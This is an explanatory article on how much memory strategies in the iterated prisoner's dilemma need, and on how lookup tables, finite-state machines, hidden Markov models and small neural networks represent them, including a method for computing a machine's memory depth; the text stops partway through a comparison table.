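# How much memory a strategy needs in repeated games, and how to represent it

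## What does it mean for a strategy to have memory?

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and a strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next move based on what has happened so far. Strategies differ in how much of the past they use. Some ignore it, many of the best known use only the previous round, and a few can still depend on the opening move after a thousand rounds. Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists have studied how useful such memory is, and most of them have worked with one small game, the prisoner's dilemma.

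### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Each player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker named the game and gave it its story, in which two arrested robbers each decide whether to confess.

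A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest possible payoff against a given opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. When the players meet only once, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

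The standard symbols for the four payoffs are T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

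Work on evolution often uses a special case, the donation game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Mutual cooperation pays b − c, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets b and a lone cooperator gets −c. Defecting saves c whatever the other player does, whereas with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Researchers can therefore describe the whole game by the ratio c/b. For example, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) fix b at 1 and vary only c in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*.

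### Known and uncertain endings

In a repeated game, players can remember earlier moves and have a reason to use that memory, because a player can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next. Whether that threat can deter defection depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It works even if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, as long as each knows that the other knows it. Real players do not follow it closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much like people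 in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument assumes too much about what players believe about each other's rationality.

If the players don't know which round will be the last, backward induction has no round to start from. The usual model gives the game a fixed probability δ of continuing after each round. Against an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, always cooperating earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, or at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. This maximum equals the payoff from cooperating at δ = 1/2, and cooperating earns more for any larger δ. So when another round is more likely than not, two players who both use this rule are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate in every round. Two players who always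 defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Much of the theory sets δ to 1. The game then lasts forever, and the score is the average payoff per round, so a single early gain of 5 does not affect it.

### From a history to a move

The history of a game is the full record of both players' moves so far. A strategy assigns a move, or a probability of cooperating, to every possible history. For example, *Repeated games* (2025), a teacher's note on a classroom tournament, quotes a student: "We will cooperate until you defect and then we will defect forever". This is a complete strategy because it determines the next move after any history.

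Each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds can produce 4¹⁰ histories, more than a million, and an unrestricted strategy may respond differently to each one. Theorists therefore limit what a strategy can take into account. A memory-n strategy depends only on both players' moves in the last n rounds, and a reactive-n strategy only on the opponent's last n moves. As Schmid and colleagues note, a player who remembers more can carry out any strategy available to a player who remembers less. For example, "always defect" is also a memory-5 strategy that defects whatever happened in the last five rounds. A strategy's memory depth measures how much memory it actually uses. It is the smallest n for which the strategy is a memory-n strategy, or infinity if no finite n is enough.

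A memory-one strategy can be written as four probabilities of cooperating, one each for CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the opponent's. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses this notation for the first five strategies below. Tit for Two Tats depends on the last two rounds, and *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) represents it as a reactive-2 strategy, with one probability of cooperating for each possible sequence of the opponent's last two moves.

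| Strategy | Rule | Probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Defect in every round. | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move. | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous Tit for Tat | Play Tit for Tat, but cooperate after a defection with a fixed probability g. | (1, g, 1, g) |
| Grim | Cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
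| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3; change it if it earned 1 or 0. | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Tit for Two Tats | Defect only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds. | (1, 1, 1, 0), for the opponent's CC, CD, DC, DD |

In the donation game, Generous Tit for Tat cooperates after an opponent's defection with probability g, usually set to 1 − c/b, where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. This is the highest value of g at which an opponent still gains nothing by defecting. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the strategy leaves two in three defections unpunished on average.

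Grim is a memory-one strategy, even though its rule refers to the entire past, because the player's own last move shows whether there had been a defection before that round. A Grim player who cooperated in the last round had seen no defection before it, and one who defected had already seen one.

That holds only while players do what they intend. An execution error occurs when a player makes the opposite of the move they intended, and researchers call a game with such errors noisy. If errors occur with probability ε, a player who means to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At an error rate of 1%, Tit for Tat changes from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). These small changes can have a large effect on play, because a single error is enough to start two Grim players defecting against each other.

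### Calculating a long-run payoff

When both players use memory-one strategies, nobody needs to simulate the game to find out how it goes. Write the first player's four probabilities as p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and the second player's as q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, each list in the order CC, CD, DC, DD as that player sees it. After a round in which the first player cooperated and the second defected, the first cooperates with probability p₂. The second player sees the same round as DC, and so cooperates with probability q₃. The chance that both cooperate next is the product p₂q₃. The same reasoning fills in the whole table, with outcomes named from the first player's side:

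| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

A process like this, where the chances for the next step depend only on the present state, is a Markov chain. We calculate its stationary distribution, which is a set of four shares of time, one for each state, that add up to 1 and stay the same after one more step through the table. The first player's average payoff is 3 times the share of CC, plus 0 times the share of CD, plus 5 times the share of DC, plus 1 times the share of DD.

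Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, supply a good example in the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which they designed to take more than an equal share of the gains. Let it meet an opponent who always cooperates. The opponent never defects, so only CC and DC can occur. From CC the game moves to DC with probability 2/13, and from DC it returns to CC with probability 7/26. In the long run the two moves must balance:

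share of CC × 2/13 = share of DC × 7/26

The shares are therefore in the ratio 7 to 4, so 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. The first player averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91.

Opening moves, which this calculation left out, sometimes matter a great deal. Two Tit for Tat players who both open with cooperation each earn 3 a round forever. If only one opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 a round. If both open with defection, they each earn 1 a round. The chain has several stationary distributions in this case, and the first round determines which one applies. For this reason, *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) specifies a memory-one strategy by five numbers, where the fifth is the probability of cooperating in the first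 round.

The difficulty disappears when every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because any outcome can then follow any other. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, keeps strategies slightly away from 0 and 1 partly for this reason. Execution errors have the same effect. With any error rate, however small, two Tit for Tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes in the long run and average 2.25, whatever their first moves were. The method also works for longer memory, but it needs a larger table. With two remembered rounds, the chain has 16 states.

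A formula for payoffs also lets us search for best responses by calculation. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, showed that the payoff against a fixed memory-one opponent is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in p₁ to p₄. The best response need not be unique. For example, against a player who always cooperates, Always Defect earns 5 a round, and so does (1/2, 0, 0, 0), because it never cooperates again after its first defection.

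### Rounds, states and numbers to set

A strategy's memory can be measured by how many past rounds it takes into account, how many internal states the player must keep distinct between rounds, or how many parameters a designer or training procedure must set. Evolutionary biologists tend to count rounds and economists tend to count states, while anyone who trains strategies by computer soon has to count parameters. These counts can differ widely for the same strategy.

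The memory of Tit for Two Tats can be measured as two moves, three internal states or four probabilities. The strategy depends on the opponent's last two moves, but a player can follow it with three internal states, which record whether the opponent's current run of defections has length zero, one, or at least two. Written as a reactive-2 strategy, it has four probabilities, one for each pair of moves by the opponent, while a general memory-2 strategy has 16.

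A strategy defined by fewer probabilities can still require just as much memory. Glynatsi and colleagues study counting strategies, which respond only to how often the opponent cooperated in the last n rounds and not to when. For n = 10, a counting strategy has 11 probabilities, while a general reactive-10 strategy has 1,024. The player must still remember the opponent's last ten moves in order. After each new round the oldest move drops out of the count, and the player needs to know whether it was a cooperation or a defection to update the total.

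The number of probabilities that define a strategy reveals little about how far back it looks. Gambler, which Glynatsi and Knight use as their example of longer memory, bases its probability of cooperating on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last move and its own last move. These make 16 combinations, each with its own probability, and the opening move adds a seventeenth. A memory-2 strategy has 16 probabilities without its opening moves, so the two are about equally large problems for a training procedure. But the memory-2 strategy has a depth of at most two, while Gambler's depth is infinite if its probabilities vary with the opponent's first moves, because those moves still affect play in round 1,000.

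The number of parameters in a strategy matters most when the strategy is trained, because each extra parameter enlarges the space to be searched. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used automatic search to fit strategies to a collection of more than 170 opponents. A strategy designed by hand needs no such search, but it can still need a great deal of memory. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes one example, Gradual, which keeps a tally of the opponent's defections, punishes them with longer and longer runs of defection, and then cooperates for two rounds to calm things down. In a game without end, this tally can grow without limit, so no fixed number of states could hold it.

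## How do tables, machines and networks store a strategy?

Someone has to choose a format for a strategy before a computer can play it or a training procedure can improve it. The same strategy often fits several formats at very different sizes, and some strategies fit only one. Most of the examples below come from Axelrod, an open-source Python library of more than 200 strategies, named after the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Harper and colleagues used the library to train their strategies.

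### Lookup tables

A lookup table gives one move for each remembered history. In every round the player finds the row that matches the most recent moves and plays the move in that row. Tit for Two Tats needs four rows, in which the older of the opponent's two moves comes first:

| Opponent's last two moves | Next move |
|---|---|
| CC | C |
| CD | C |
| DC | C |
| DD | D |

The table cannot supply the first two moves, because the opponent has not yet made two moves to look up. The Axelrod library's lookup-table code keeps these opening moves in a separate list, which is C, C for Tit for Two Tats. The code also puts the rows in a fixed order, so the four letters CCCD define the whole table. Tit for Tat needs two rows, and a player who always cooperates needs one.

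A full memory-n table covers both players' moves, so it has 4ⁿ rows, and each row can hold C or D:

| n | Rows | Different tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Some of these tables lead to identical play. A player who opens with D and has D in the rows for DC and DD never cooperates, and so never reaches the rows for CC and CD, whatever they contain. Four of the 16 memory-one tables therefore produce the same play as Always Defect. If execution errors occur, the player sometimes reaches the other two rows, and the four tables become four different strategies.

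Robert Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a memory-three table as the chromosome in a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and mutates candidate solutions. Sixty-four genes, each a C or a D, give the response to every possible history of three rounds. Six more genes give both players' moves in three imaginary rounds before the game. The player looks up these imaginary rounds in round 1, the last two of them and the one real round in round 2, and only real rounds from round 4 onwards. This handles the opening more flexibly than a fixed list does, because the second move can already depend on the opponent's first.

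The 70 genes allow 2⁷⁰ chromosomes, or about 10²¹. Axelrod estimated that a computer checking 100 chromosomes a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than 1% of them. The figure is nearer 4% for a universe 13.8 billion years old, but an exhaustive search is still impractical. Here too, many chromosomes share a strategy. Thirty-two encode Tit for Tat, because only the opponent's latest imaginary move affects how it plays.

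One advantage of a table is that people can read it row by row. Axelrod found that most of the evolved chromosomes had C in the row for three rounds of mutual cooperation and D in the row for three rounds of mutual defection. Most also had D in the row where the opponent defected after two rounds of mutual cooperation.

A table of 64 rows can also hold a different selection of moves. Harper and colleagues trained tables that use the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two moves. These six moves have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, as many as three full rounds. The Axelrod library stores the trained table as a string of 64 letters, 25 of which are C. The first four letters, CDDC, apply when both players have cooperated for the last two rounds. The player then cooperates if the opponent opened with CC or DD, but defects if the opponent opened with CD or DC. After three rounds of mutual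 cooperation, a memory-three table responds the same way however the opponent opened. But it can respond to a defection three rounds ago, which the table with opening moves leaves out once the opening is over.

### Tables of probabilities

Gambler, introduced in the previous section, has the same kind of rows but stores a probability of cooperating in each one. Since a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many such tables, so the useful count is the number of free parameters. A memory-n table has 4ⁿ, and the table with opening moves has 64.

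Training does not always use much of this freedom. Harper and colleagues trained a Gambler with 64 rows, and 52 of its probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, so it chooses at random in only 12 situations. Their trained memory-one strategy has the probabilities (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.121). After an opponent exploits it, it cooperates about half the time, but after it exploits an opponent, it always defects again.

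Randomness can replace counting. A Generous Tit for Tat player who forgives one defection in three on average doesn't need to remember when it last forgave. A deterministic player who forgives exactly every third defection has to keep count, and a short table of recent moves can lose that count when the opponent defects only rarely, because earlier defections drop out of the table.

### Finite-state machines

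A finite-state machine stores an internal state instead of a list of recent moves. *Evolving Finite State Automata* (Ashlock, 2001) compares the states to the tumblers of a combination lock, which track how many numbers the user has already dialled. Either the machine's designer or a training procedure determines what each state stands for.

The machine comes in two forms. A Moore machine attaches a move to each state, and the player simply plays the move of the current state. A Mealy machine attaches a move to each combination of a state and the opponent's last move. Ashlock writes Tit for Two Tats as a Mealy machine with two states. The player opens with C and starts in state 1:

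| Current state | If the opponent cooperated | If the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play C, stay in 1 | Play C, go to 2 |
| 2 | Play C, go to 1 | Play D, stay in 2 |

Suppose the opponent plays C, D, D, C. After the first C, the player cooperates and stays in state 1. After the first D, the player still cooperates but goes to state 2. The second D arrives while the player is in state 2, so the player defects. After the final C, the player cooperates again and returns to state 1.

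The same strategy needs three states as a Moore machine:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 3 |

The Moore machine needs the extra state because it can respond to the second defection only by entering a state whose move is D. For the same reason, Tit for Tat needs two Moore states but only one Mealy state. Win-Stay Lose-Shift needs two in either form. In general, any Moore machine can be converted to a Mealy machine with the same number of states, but converting a Mealy machine to a Moore machine can double the number.

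In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues define a Mealy machine by a first move, a set of states S, a starting state and two functions. The set of moves is M = {C, D}. The output function λ: S × M → M gives the next move from the current state and the opponent's last move. For Tit for Two Tats, λ(1, D) = C and λ(2, D) = D. The transition function f: S × M × M → S gives the next state from the current state, the opponent's last move and the player's own next move. The third input adds no information, because λ already determines it from the first two.

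Adding one state to Tit for Two Tats can turn it into a strategy that punishes forever. *Strategy Archetypes*, a page in the Axelrod library's documentation, describes a player who cooperates until the opponent defects twice in a row and then always defects. The first two states work as they do in Tit for Two Tats, except that a second defection in a row sends the player to a third state, where the player stays and always plays D.

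A Mealy machine with k states has 2k cells, one for each combination of state and opponent's move. Each cell holds one of two moves and one of k next states, so there are 2k ways to fill a cell and (2k)²ᵏ possible machines. That makes 4 machines with one state, 256 with two, about 16.8 million with four and 32³², or 2¹⁶⁰, with 16. Ashlock and colleagues store a 16-state machine in 161 bits: one for the first move, 32 for the moves in the cells and 128 for the next states, at four bits each. A Moore machine has one move per state instead of one per cell, so there are 2ᵏk²ᵏ possible machines with k states, or 2¹⁴⁴ with 16.

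Counting machines overstates the variety of strategies much more than counting tables does, because renumbering the states changes a machine's description but not its play, and some states may be unreachable. Of the 256 two-state Mealy machines, 64 never leave state 1. After the opening move, 16 of these always cooperate, 16 always defect, 16 copy the opponent's last move and 16 do the opposite. Ashlock and colleagues found that filling in machines at random produces a population strongly biased towards simple strategies. Training can also leave states unused. Harper and colleagues trained a 16-state machine in which two states play no part in its behaviour, and another machine in the library began training with ten states but could reach only six of them by the end.

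A machine of this kind responds only to the opponent's moves, which matters when execution errors occur. For example, suppose two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players are cooperating when the first defects by mistake. If both use lookup tables, the first player uses the row for its actual last move, D. The next two rounds are DD and CC, so cooperation resumes in the second. If both use Ashlock's two-state machine, the first player's state still corresponds to the intended C. The next three rounds are CD, DD and CC, so recovery takes one round longer. Without errors, the table and the machine play identically.

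### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model adds chance to the machine. *Strategy index*, the Axelrod library's catalogue, calls its version "essentially a stochastic FSM" (finite-state machine). In each round, the opponent's last move selects one of two tables of transition probabilities. The player draws the next state from the row for the current state, then draws a move using the new state's probability of cooperating. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the result is an ordinary Moore machine. The states are "hidden" because an opponent sees only the moves.

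For a model with five states, the library stores 56 numbers: two tables of 25 transition probabilities, five probabilities of cooperating and the first move. The probabilities in each row of the tables must add up to 1, so each of the ten rows has four free probabilities instead of five. With the five probabilities of cooperating, this makes 45 free parameters, not counting the first move and the starting state. For n states the number is 2n² − n, or 496 for 16 states. It grows with the square of n because every state needs a probability of leading to every other state. Axelrod-Dojo's *Genetic Algorithm*, a page on the library's training software, explains that each mutation changes a probability by at most 0.25, and that the software then rescales the rows so they add up to 1 again.

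A model with only two states can represent a strategy that a table of probabilities covering a fixed number of recent rounds can approximate closely but never match exactly. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and switches states with probability 0.01 in each round, whatever the opponent does. Several recent defections by the player suggest that it is in the second state, but its earlier moves always add a little more evidence, and the table leaves out all moves before a certain round.

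### Neural networks

The neural network in the Axelrod library takes 17 inputs that summarise the history. Twelve of them describe the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. Each move has one input that is 1 if the move was C and another that is 1 if it was D, and both are 0 if the move has not happened yet. The other five are each player's total cooperations and defections and the number of rounds so far.

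These inputs feed a layer of hidden nodes. Each node multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with 0. A last set of weights combines the nodes into one output. With inputs x₁ to x₁₇, the calculation is:

node j: hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼ₁₇x₁₇)

output: y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

The player cooperates if y is greater than 0 and defects otherwise. Each node has 17 input weights, one bias and one output weight, so a network with five nodes has 95 parameters and one with ten nodes has 190. The library contains trained networks of both sizes.

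Go By Majority, which Gail Grisell entered in the second of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, shows what the running totals make possible. The player cooperates as long as the opponent has cooperated at least as often as they have defected. One hidden node is enough:

h = max(0, 1 + opponent's cooperations − opponent's defections)

After three cooperations and three defections, h is 1 and the player cooperates. One more defection brings h to 0, and the player defects.

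The 95 parameters provide fewer than 95 degrees of freedom. The opponent's cooperations and defections always add up to the number of rounds, so some inputs repeat information in others. Doubling a node's bias and input weights while halving its output weight also leaves every move the same.

The choice of inputs sets a firmer limit, because two histories with the same 17 numbers lead to the same move however many hidden nodes the network has. A newer player in the library avoids this choice by taking the outcomes of individual rounds and their positions in the game as inputs. It uses attention, a method that lets a network learn which parts of a sequence to weigh most heavily.

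### What fits in one format but not in another

The table below compares the smallest versions of seven rules in an infinitely repeated game without execution errors. The rows of a lookup table may use any fixed number of the player's own last moves, the opponent's last moves and the opponent's first moves. The networks use the library's 17 inputs and hand-chosen weights.

| Rule | Lookup table rows | Mealy machine states | Hidden nodes |
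|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Two Tats | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate first, then repeat the opponent's first move forever | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate five times, defect once and start again | 32 | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate for ten rounds, then defect forever once the opponent has defected at any point | 2,048 | 19 | 2 |
| Copy the opponent's move from four rounds ago | 16 | 8 | Impossible |
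| Go By Majority | Impossible | Impossible | 1 |

Machines are good at counting up to a fixed limit. A machine can follow the rule with ten rounds of grace, Morton Davis's entry in Axelrod's first tournament, using 19 states. These record how many of the ten rounds have passed and whether the opponent has defected yet. A lookup table needs 2¹¹ (2,048) rows for the same rule, one for each combination of the opponent's last ten moves and the player's own last move.

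A cycle also requires counting. In Ashlock's example, a machine reads the repeating string 111110 one digit at a time and has to predict the next digit. Four states are not enough, because the machine has to tell five successive 1s apart. If it returned to an earlier state while still reading 1s, it would loop and never predict the 0. Four states are just enough for the string 001111, which has only four 1s in a row. The network in the table handles its cycle by arithmetic. Its single node computes max(0, 5 − rounds so far + 6 × own defections), which falls to 0 after five rounds and rises again after each defection.

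Tables do better when a player needs to know exactly when something happened. To copy moves after a delay, a machine needs a separate state for every possible sequence of moves it has yet to copy. With a delay of six rounds, a table needs 64 rows and a Mealy machine needs 32 states. A 16-state machine is too small for this rule, even though its description takes 161 bits and the table's rows take only 64 bits. The network also fails, because its 17 inputs are the same whether the opponent's only defection came three or four rounds ago, but the rule requires different moves in the two cases.

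Training often depends on controlling how far back a strategy can look, which is easier with lookup tables than with machines. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) points out that researchers can easily restrict a population of tables to one memory depth, whereas a machine's memory depth is not simply its number of states.

If a game has a maximum length, a finite-state machine can represent any strategy, because it can have a state for every possible history. *Strategy Archetypes* says that finite-state machines can in theory represent every strategy, though for most strategies this is impractical. Go By Majority is a counterexample to the first claim when the game has no end. The opponent's cooperations can outnumber their defections by any amount, and each amount needs its own state because it determines how many further defections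 the player will tolerate.

Theoretical work on perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, also shows the contrast between totals and states. A basic perceptron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold. A library network with one hidden node does the same with its 17 inputs, so it can follow Go By Majority but not Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which a machine can follow with only two states.

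To see why, count C as 1 and D as 0, and let a and b be the weights on the player's own last move and the opponent's last move. Suppose the player cooperates if the weighted sum exceeds θ. The strategy cooperates after DD, so 0 > θ. It defects after CD and DC, so a ≤ θ and b ≤ θ, which gives a + b ≤ 2θ. Since θ is negative, 2θ < θ, so a + b < θ. But the strategy also cooperates after CC, which requires a + b > θ. Adding earlier moves does not help, because in round 3 the only other moves are the player's opening C, which never varies, and the opponent's first move, which always equals the player's second.

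*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) shows that perceptrons and finite automata can each implement some strategies that the other cannot. It then analyzes a game of known length in which one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron. Backward induction would normally lead both players to defect in every round, but cooperation in almost every round can be an equilibrium outcome if the limits on the machines' complexity are tight enough and the game is long enough. This holds even if the automaton has more states than the game has rounds, and so can count down to the last round. A similar result holds when both players use sufficiently simple perceptrons.

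## Why can a two-state machine depend on the whole past?

A push-button lamp needs one bit of memory to record whether it is on. That bit depends on every press since the lamp was new, so watching only the button for an hour while nobody presses it doesn't reveal whether the lamp is on. Similarly, one strategy may need only two internal states and still have infinite memory depth, while another may need dozens of states to track a few recent rounds.

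### Turning remembered rounds into states

Every strategy with a finite memory depth fits in a finite-state machine. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, treat each remembered history as a state, which gives a memory-n strategy 4ⁿ states in a two-player game. The first few rounds need extra states, unless the player starts from an imaginary history. Many of the states turn out to be redundant, and a standard procedure from computer science merges them:

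1. Divide the histories into two groups, one for each move the strategy makes next.
2. Split a group if the same move by the opponent takes some of its members to one group and some to another.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes one state.

Tit for Two Tats depends on the last two rounds, which have 16 possible histories. The player defects after the four in which the opponent defected twice and cooperates after the other 12. Four of those 12 end with a single defection by the opponent, so the player defects if the opponent defects again. The other eight end with the opponent cooperating, so the player still cooperates after one more defection. The group of 12 therefore splits into eight and four, and no group splits further. This gives the three-state Moore machine from the previous section. The same procedure reduces Tit for Tat from four states to two.

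A state machine's size advantage over a table grows with the number of players and rounds. In a three-player game, a table covering three rounds has 512 rows, because nine moves with two options each make 2⁹ histories. Murase and Baek reduced one such strategy, whose table was hard to interpret, to ten states. They could then describe individual states in words, such as full trust, or apology after an accidental defection.

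### Why the smallest machine has the size it has

The merging procedure works because two histories can share a state if the player would behave identically after either one. The rest of a strategy after a given history is itself a strategy, which we call a continuation. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define a strategy's complexity as its number of distinct continuations, and observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play it. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the same result as a proposition about Moore machines.

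A machine's current state determines everything the player will do in response to the opponent's future moves. Two histories with different continuations must therefore end in different states, so a machine that plays the strategy needs at least as many states as the strategy has continuations. Using the continuations themselves as states gives a machine of exactly that size. Each continuation specifies a first move, and each possible reply by the opponent leads to a continuation that is also one of the states.

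Applying this to familiar strategies is quick:

| Strategy | Distinct continuations | Smallest Moore machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat opening with C; Tit for Tat opening with D | 2 states |
| Grim | Grim; Always Defect | 2 states |
| Copy the opponent's move from six rounds ago | One for each sequence of six moves still to copy | 64 states |
| Go By Majority | One for each possible lead of cooperations over defections | No finite machine |

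The number of continuations depends on which histories are allowed. Neyman includes only histories in which the player has followed the strategy, whereas Kalai and Stanford include every history, even those in which the player deviated. Both counts are two for Tit for Tat and Grim, but they differ for TFT-ATFT, a memory-two strategy that plays Tit for Tat until the player makes an error and then switches to a short routine to repair the damage. A player who never errs plays Tit for Tat, which has two continuations. The full table, including the rows reached only after an error, has six.

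### A machine that separates odd from even

A strategy's number of continuations says nothing about how long ago the events that separate them took place. T.J. Gaffney, Marc Harper and Vincent Knight give a small example in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner’s dilemma*. Theirs is a Mealy machine. Let the player open with C in state 1:

| Current state | If the opponent cooperated | If the opponent defected |
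|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play C, go to 2 | Play C, stay in 1 |
| 2 | Play C, go to 1 | Play D, stay in 2 |

The player always answers cooperation with cooperation. Each cooperation by the opponent switches the state, so the player is in state 1 after an even number of cooperations and in state 2 after an odd number. The state affects play only when the opponent defects. The player ignores the defection in state 1 and punishes it in state 2.

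Suppose one opponent cooperates in round 1 and another defects. Both then cooperate for 1,000 rounds and defect in round 1,002. The player punishes the first opponent for that defection, after 1,001 cooperations, but not the second, after 1,000. The player has cooperated in all 1,002 rounds of both games, so the last 1,001 rounds are identical, yet the player's next moves differ. Since the run of cooperation could have been any length, no finite number of past rounds is enough to determine the next move, and the memory depth is infinite.

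Knowing the round number would not help, because both games have the same length. Some theorists do let players with limited recall know the round number, as Mailath and Olszewski do for the general result in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*.

This strategy fits in two states only because the machine is a Mealy machine; as a Moore machine, it needs three. In a two-state Moore machine, one state plays C and the other plays D, unless the player always makes the same move. The player's own last move therefore identifies the state the machine was in, and that state and the opponent's last move determine the next one. So without execution errors, no two-state Moore machine has a memory depth greater than one.

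Infinite depth describes the worst case. In the odd-even machine, the reply to any defection reveals the state, and from then on an observer can track it by counting the opponent's cooperations. If the opponent defects with probability 10% in each round, the chance that 50 consecutive rounds contain no defection is about 0.5%. A player who remembers a few dozen rounds could therefore imitate the machine almost perfectly against this opponent, but would not know how to reply after a long run without a defection.

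### How to calculate a machine's depth

For larger machines, it is hard to tell from the diagram whether a cycle like this exists. Gaffney and colleagues developed an algorithm that determines whether one exists and gives the exact depth if it is finite. Its basic unit, which they call a memit, records the player's own move in a round, the machine's state when it reads the opponent's move, and the opponent's move. For example, C2D means that the player cooperated, the machine was in state 2 and the opponent defected. An observer can see both moves but not the machine's state.

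The algorithm has five steps:

1. Remove any states that the machine can never reach from its starting state.
2. List the units that can occur, and draw an arrow from each unit to those that can follow it in the next round.
3. Find every pair of units that look alike, meaning that they have the same two moves but different states. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if the two units in the first can lead to the two units in the second.
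4. If no units look alike, the depth is 0 for a strategy that always makes the same move and 1 for any other.
5. Otherwise, find the longest path of arrows that ends in a pair whose two states would respond differently to some move by the opponent. The depth is the number of pairs on this path plus one. If the path can include a cycle, the depth is infinite.

Each arrow between pairs represents another round in which the observer still can't tell two states apart. The longest path therefore gives the longest stretch of play after which the observer can still be unsure of the next move. After one more round, the observer knows what the next move will be.

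The two-state machine for Tit for Two Tats makes a good comparison with the odd-even machine. Both have the same six units: C1C, C1D, C2C, C2D, D2C and D2D. There is no D1C or D1D, because neither player ever enters state 1 while playing D. Both machines also have the same two pairs that look alike, and they differ only in what follows:

| Pair | Tit for Two Tats | Odd-even machine |
|---|---|---|
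| C1C and C2C | Both units lead to state 1, so the doubt ends. | The states swap and the player cooperates either way, so the doubt continues. |
| C1D and C2D | One unit leads to C and the other to D, so the next move reveals the difference. | One unit leads to C and the other to D, so the next move reveals the difference. |

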